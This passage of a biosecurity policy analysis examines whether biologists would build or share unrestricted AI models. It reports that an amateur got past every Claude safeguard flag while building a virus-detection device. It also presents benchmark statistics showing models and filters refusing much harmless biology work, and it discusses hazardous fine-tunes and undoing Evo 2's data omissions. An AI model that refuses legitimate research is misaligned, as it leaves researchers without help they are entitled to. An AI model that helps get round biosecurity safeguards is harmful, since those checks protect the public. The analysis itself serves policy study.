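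A drug company reportedly refused to supply an existing treatment that looked suitable. The director of the university's RNA institute then used Conyngham's data to make the vaccine in less than two months. Roberts, in *ChatGPT and AlphaFold Help Design Personalized Vaccine for Dog with Cancer*, also stresses that Conyngham worked with scientists. The models helped an outsider take part in serious research, but he still needed a professional laboratory.

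In 2025 another amateur, a self-described generalist with no science background, got further working alone, using Anthropic's Claude models to build a device that tests for low levels of virus. The project cost less than $3,000 and took three attempts, in February, July and December. The first two stalled when the hardware went wrong, but by December the models could help solve most problems as they arose, and the device worked.

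Claude's safeguards flagged about 14% of the conversations as possible biological risks, but the amateur got past every flag. Suppliers of DNA and other materials were a bigger obstacle, because they asked for evidence of a real business, and satisfying them took about two weeks. The project was harmless, so it doesn't show that the same checks would have failed to stop a dangerous request.

Both people published success stories, and someone who gave up after a refusal would be less likely to write about it. Still, the device builder's experience fits what Rodriguez and colleagues found when they compared the laboratory advice of 2025 and 2026 models. Refusals did not stop either person's work, and neither is reported to have used an uncensored model or trained a new one.

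### Whether they would modify open models and share them

DIY biologists have some reasons to prefer open-weight models. Their movement grew out of open-source culture, many of them dislike depending on institutions, and a lab with little money would welcome a free assistant. The device builder resented having to look like an established company to buy ordinary supplies. But the builder also suggested that AI companies should perhaps not build models that can kill people, so someone can want freedom to do science without wanting every model to be unrestricted.

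DIY biology groups have less reason to fine-tune. A community lab might like a model that knows its equipment and can answer beginners' questions, but it could get much of that by giving an ordinary model the lab's manuals to read. There is no well-known example of a DIY biology group publishing its own fine-tune. A volunteer with a day job would also find it easier to wait for the next general model than to fine-tune one, as hobbyists interested in hacking do.

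Suppose that one DIY biologist in 100 would train and publish a biology model. A lab with nine active members would have about a 9% chance of including such a person. If all 64 labs in the directory were that size, they would include about six such people in total. Six people could maintain a useful project if they found one another, but that is less likely when labs barely communicate.

If they made something useful, many would want to share it. They gave away the plans for their DNA-copying machine, and both codes encourage people to share knowledge. But people may share less when money is involved. Eireiner describes graduate students who built a laboratory robot in a Canadian community lab so that their university could not claim rights to it. People who hoped to start a company might also keep a valuable model to themselves.

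An openly hazardous fine-tune would break the most explicit rule in both codes, and its maker would probably lose friends and access to a lab. But a general model for troubleshooting experiments would be within the rules, so its makers could publish it proudly under their own names, and someone dangerous could download it along with everyone else. DIY biologists are therefore more likely to help such a person unintentionally than to contribute to a community devoted to biological weapons.

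### Early warning and new arrivals

Supporters of community labs say the labs make DIY biology safer. Beginners learn safe habits there, and experienced members can discourage a bad idea before it becomes an experiment. One Canadian told Eireiner that the work is hard enough that people have to join the community to succeed. A person who needs help has to explain what they are doing, which gives others a chance to object or call the FBI. Heavy-handed regulation could push such people to work in secret.

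This protection depends on beginners needing other people. Eireiner quotes Amino Labs, a Canadian company that sells biology kits, telling customers to "let the kits be your mentors!" An AI model can do much more of a mentor's job than a kit can, because it answers questions and helps troubleshoot. The device builder learned to run experiments at home without joining a lab, so they never had to persuade a director that the project was safe.

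Community labs will notice less if fewer people use them, even if they stay just as vigilant. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose members would recognise half of the dangerous people who joined. If 80% of dangerous people needed a lab, members would recognise 40% of the total. If AI models reduced the share who needed a lab to 20%, members would recognise only 10%. Closing labs would have much the same effect, because people who kept experimenting would have to do it at home.

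Excluding people has a similar drawback. One organiser of the COVID-19 platform thought a person with an unethical idea might realise they were in the wrong place and leave to form "a secret little group". Their departure would protect the platform's reputation, but nobody on the platform would know what the group did next unless a member reported it.

AI companies can take over some of the monitoring. Anthropic's systems detected the device builder's project but didn't stop it. If someone runs an open-weight model on a home computer, suppliers of DNA and equipment might be the only outsiders who could notice the project.

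Biology experiments can become available to more people without becoming less supervised. *MIT Cloud Laboratory for Learning* (2026) describes a planned service that would let anyone with an internet connection run real biology experiments remotely. It could bring in many people who have never met another DIY biologist, but the experiments would take place in somebody else's laboratory, where staff could review and record each request.

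## Demand for unrestricted models among biologists

The DIY biology movement is small, but many more people do biology for a living. The safeguards on leading AI models sometimes block their ordinary work, and a virologist whose questions go unanswered has a lawful reason to want a model that doesn't refuse. If many such scientists turned to open-weight models and shared improved versions, biology would have something like the large, respectable community that offensive security already has.

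### How often models refuse harmless work

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, May 2026) tested 19 models on the same 141 protein-design requests. The requests came in sets of three that asked for the same kind of work and differed only in the protein involved: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a germ that needs fairly strict containment or is a World Health Organization priority, and, in the riskiest version, a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly regulated pathogens. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for one open-weight model to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6.

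Many of the refused requests were the harmless versions, which asked about human proteins. Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% of these, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% and GPT-5.5 refused 57.9%. But 13 of the 19 models refused 6% or fewer, so how often a researcher was refused depended mostly on which model they used. Refusal rates also varied by task. Anthropic's models refused about 10% of requests to predict a human protein's structure and 84% of requests to design an enzyme.

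Weidener and colleagues tested whether models refused dangerous requests but not harmless ones by subtracting each model's refusal rate on human proteins from its rate on the riskiest proteins. A perfect model would score 1. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.79. Kimi K2.6 scored 0.04 because it refused nearly everything. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.23, down from 0.67 for the previous version, which had already refused all of the riskiest requests. The score fell because the new version refused more than twice as many harmless requests.

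This score rests on the debatable assumption that a model should refuse the riskiest version. One of those requests is for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, and research on an antidote might begin the same way. Turner, in *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*, also notes that the company behind the study sells AI tools for biology, though he finds the study's design hard to dismiss.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on longer jobs, most of which involved attached data files. It included 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks that look like real projects but hide a hazard in the data. Nearly all of the 16 combinations of model and agent software tested refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones.

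Most of these refusals came from filters that AI companies run separately from the model itself. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model declined only another 4%. The filters seem to react to words such as "pathogen", which virologists can hardly avoid. People at two biotechnology firms made the benchmark, and both firms would benefit from looser filters. Patrick Boyle, who helped make it, describes his daily experience with leading models as "one of frustration" in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*.

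*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a study by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, had a more reassuring result. Fifteen experts wrote 542 questions in three sets. They want models to refuse 249 of the questions for practically everyone, because the answers could contribute to a catastrophe. Another 149 concern valuable research that people could misuse, and the experts want models to answer these only for verified scientists. The remaining 144 are harmless, though many are close to the restricted topics. Most of the 52 models tested answered more than 98% of the harmless questions, and even the most cautious answered 76%.

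| Study | What counts as harmless | What counts as dangerous | Refusals, harmless | Refusals, dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weidener and colleagues | Design work on a human protein | The same work on a toxin or tightly regulated pathogen | 0–92% | 0–100% |
| Wintermute and colleagues | Tasks from published research | Invented tasks with a concealed hazard | 7–74% | 1–62% |
| Marshall and colleagues | Questions that experts judged safe | Questions that experts would restrict | 0–24% | 6–96% |

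The studies disagree mainly because they define harmless work differently. SecureBio's harmless questions tend to be short and conceptual, like those a student might ask. Its middle set includes general laboratory methods for working with viruses, and the benchmark scores refusal as correct on those when the user is unverified. A virologist might consider the same methods routine. A model could therefore do well on SecureBio's test and still frustrate the people Wintermute and colleagues had in mind.

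These figures go out of date quickly. When SecureBio retested four models in July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on dangerous questions had risen from 45.5% to 73.5% within weeks, while GPT-5.5's had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3%. Gemini still answered nearly all the harmless questions, so stricter safeguards don't have to get in students' way. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) reports similar results for a newer model, Beam, which refused 64.6% of the dangerous questions and answered 97.2% of the harmless ones.

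Anthropic has loosened its filters since these tests. When a filter flags a question to Claude Fable 5, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut these substitutions in biology by about 85%. The update mostly helped people with everyday questions about health or schoolwork. According to The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'*, questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the less capable model, so working biologists gained the least.

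### Whether refused biologists move to open models

A biologist who gives up on a closed model may not need an uncensored one. Two of the open-weight models that Weidener and colleagues tested refused none of the requests about human proteins and almost none of the riskiest requests. In SecureBio's study, the most cautious open-weight model refused 47.1% of the dangerous questions, and the most permissive answered 379 of the 398. None of these models had been modified, and security testers can also often use open-weight models as released.

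Kimi K2.6 refused almost everything Weidener and colleagues asked, which seems unusual for a model with public weights. But SecureBio found that it refused under 30% of questions that were mostly more dangerous. The reason for the gap is unclear. The hosting service that Weidener and colleagues used may have added its own filter, which someone running a downloaded copy would not encounter.

People who complain about refusals are much easier to find than people who have switched models because of them. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a discussion on OpenAI's user forum, a virologist in Taiwan says a filter blocked a question about whether infected cells become more or less acidic. Another user says they could not get a finished manuscript proofread. In another discussion, *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, a user reports getting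 the same warning when debugging code.

Several people in the first discussion threaten to leave, but none mentions an open-weight model. A diabetes researcher plans to go back to Claude, and the virologist refers only to "other AI services". A doctoral student in immunology says the restrictions affect half of their work, but still rates OpenAI's product above its rivals for understanding and following instructions. This student, at least, prefers a more capable model even if it refuses too often.

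0dev's *OpenAI Shuts Down Protein Design Project, Driving Researcher to Open-Weight Models* describes a researcher who switched to open-weight models after OpenAI reportedly stopped a client's project. It is a website's summary of a Reddit post, so it is weak evidence even about one person. The switch that Hugging Face's defenders made during an attack is better documented, but it involved computer security rather than biology.

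A company's user forum is also a poor place to count how many customers have left. It attracts annoyed customers, and those who have already left have little reason to keep posting. The number who have moved could be much larger than these discussions suggest.

Automation gives biologists a stronger reason to switch to unrestricted models. Someone chatting with a model can rephrase a refused question, but a refusal in the middle of an automated job may stop the whole job. If a filter blocked one request in ten at random, a job with ten requests would finish only about 35% of the time. A laboratory that wants to leave an agent running overnight might accept a somewhat weaker model to avoid these interruptions.

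Even so, switching to an open model is very different from joining a community that modifies such models. A biologist can pay a hosting company for access to an open-weight model and never download the file. They might recommend it to colleagues, but they wouldn't create any modified versions. Closed models are also better, which gives biologists a reason to go back to them. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts closed models around four months ahead of open ones, and a scientist can easily subscribe to whichever model is best at the time.

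### Whether vetted access meets the need

AI companies propose to solve the problem by verifying scientists' identities and then refusing fewer of their requests. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites organisations to apply. They must prove their identity, describe their research, use the service only for approved purposes, guard against misuse by their own staff, and report any suspected misuse within 24 hours.

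OpenAI restricts its specialised biology model, GPT-Rosalind, more tightly. It first offered the model to selected business customers in April 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). Anthropic similarly restricts its most powerful models. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is open only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences.

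This could be enough for a drug company or a rich university. They can handle the paperwork, and they employ many of the people who would be most useful to an open modelling project. If their scientists get a capable model that answers their questions, those scientists have little reason to spend evenings improving a weaker one.

Researchers who work alone, or who pay for AI themselves, have a harder time. The Taiwanese virologist uses a personal account because the university has no budget for an institutional one. Others on the forum say that small laboratories can't get access for administrative reasons, and a scientist concerned about Brazil fears that the rules will widen the gap between rich and poor institutions. OpenAI concedes in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers", but limits the programme to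 selected institutions with service agreements.

The doctoral student suggests letting individuals apply each year with transcripts, grant records and published papers. That seems workable for many of them, but OpenAI would have far more people to check, and no employer would be watching over them. Marshall and colleagues favour vetted access for the middle set of questions, but warn that users may share their login details and that intent is harder to verify than identity.

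Vetted access will therefore probably satisfy the best-funded biologists first and leave out many students and small laboratories. Some of those left out could fine-tune an open model, and they might want a shared assistant for ordinary laboratory work. They have no obvious reason to make a hazardous model, but an attacker could still build on whatever they published or on the open-weight model they started from.

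### Who shares biological foundation models

Biologists already share biological foundation models with one another. These models learn from DNA, RNA or protein data instead of mainly from human language. Scientists use them, for example, to predict a protein's shape or estimate what a mutation will do.

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* lists 1,196 AI models in biology released since September 2024, including some general language models. About one in five (253) are fine-tunes of an earlier model, and 58 of those are based on ESM-2, a model trained on millions of protein sequences. Universities made most of the models in the database. Fine-tuning suits universities because a small group can start from a model that has already learned how proteins tend to vary and adapt it to one problem, such as finding where other molecules attach to a protein.

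Academic researchers have good reasons to share their work. They get credit when others cite or build on it, and publishing the code and data lets people check the results. About 58% of the models in the database come with code for running them, and 46% come with training data. Although the field is fairly open, only 23% have public weights that people can download and modify.

The database is weak evidence about hobbyists because Epoch AI built it by searching academic papers. If someone posted a protein model on Hugging Face without writing a paper, the model would probably be missing from the database. The evidence from Geneformer, the gene-activity model whose users made real technical contributions, also points to professional scientists. But a team can be small. GovAI notes that three graduate students at MIT took four months to build Boltz-1, an open model as accurate as AlphaFold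 3.

The idea of an uncensored model fits this field poorly because most of its models don't hold conversations and so have no refusals to remove. Developers who want to limit misuse usually have to restrict access or leave some data out of training, and few do either. Apart from leading language models, only 1.4% of the models in Epoch AI's database have any documented safeguard.

Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. Its makers left them out because they didn't want an openly shared model to help people design dangerous human viruses. GovAI found in 2026 that coding agents make omissions like this easier to undo, but thought the actual risk from Evo 2 was most likely low.

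### The limit set by experimental data

Training a biological model can be cheap if somebody has already paid for the data. GovAI estimates that training AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 in 2026. The model learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that took decades of laboratory work and cost about $12 billion, roughly 12,000 times as much as the original training.

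Hobbyists who make image models or role-play fine-tunes can collect suitable pictures or text at almost no cost. Biologists also have large public archives, which is why fine-tuning is so common among them. But if nobody has measured the property a model is supposed to predict, somebody has to do the experiments, and that is as slow as checking a model's advice in a laboratory. A group of volunteers could rent graphics cards but would still lack the experimental data.

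Epoch AI also thinks data holds biological models back more than computing power does. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) predicts that gaps in data will widen the divide between open and proprietary models. A drug company can pay for experiments and keep the results, so its private models may improve in ways that open ones can't. People who modify language models can wait a few months for a better open release, but waiting may work less well for people who modify biological foundation models.

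Scarce data is less certain to stop someone from building a dangerous model. GovAI considers data a strong limit, but says it is unclear whether harmful abilities require new measurements of pathogens, and that the answer may vary by biological problem. Companies and research funders are also paying for more data, mostly for good reasons. An experiment that helps a vaccine team could also produce some of the data needed for a hazardous fine-tune.

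Some scientists therefore want to restrict the data itself. Axios reported that an international group of more than 100 scientists had called for tighter controls on sensitive biological data used to train AI. Under one proposal, researchers would have to verify their identity and get approval before using the most worrying new datasets. This might keep a real obstacle in place for amateurs, but it can't do much about data that is already public.

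### What the surveys leave uncounted

No known survey counts uncensored models made specifically for biology, or hazardous biological fine-tunes. In the nearest available data, Epoch AI counts fine-tunes but does not sort them by how dangerous they are, and the closest use Lin and colleagues found for uncensored language models was medical advice and anatomy.

A simple count of models would be hard to interpret, because whether somebody made a model for harm can't be judged from its training data alone. In Epoch AI's list of training data, 38 models used GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences. A model trained on those sequences could help scientists follow an outbreak or prepare a vaccine, but some of the same predictions might interest an attacker.

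Probably few uncensored models are openly advertised for biology. A general uncensored model will usually answer biology questions, and many open-weight models rarely refuse them anyway, so a specialized version would offer biologists little. Several teams have also searched model hubs for uncensored models, and they would probably have noticed a large, clearly labelled group made for biology.

A few models specialised for hazardous biology would be easy to miss, however. If there were ten among the 3,471 original uncensored models in 10a Labs' survey, someone who checked 100 at random would have about a 75% chance of seeing none of them. A keyword search would find only those whose makers had described them honestly. To find the rest, investigators would have to test what the models can do.
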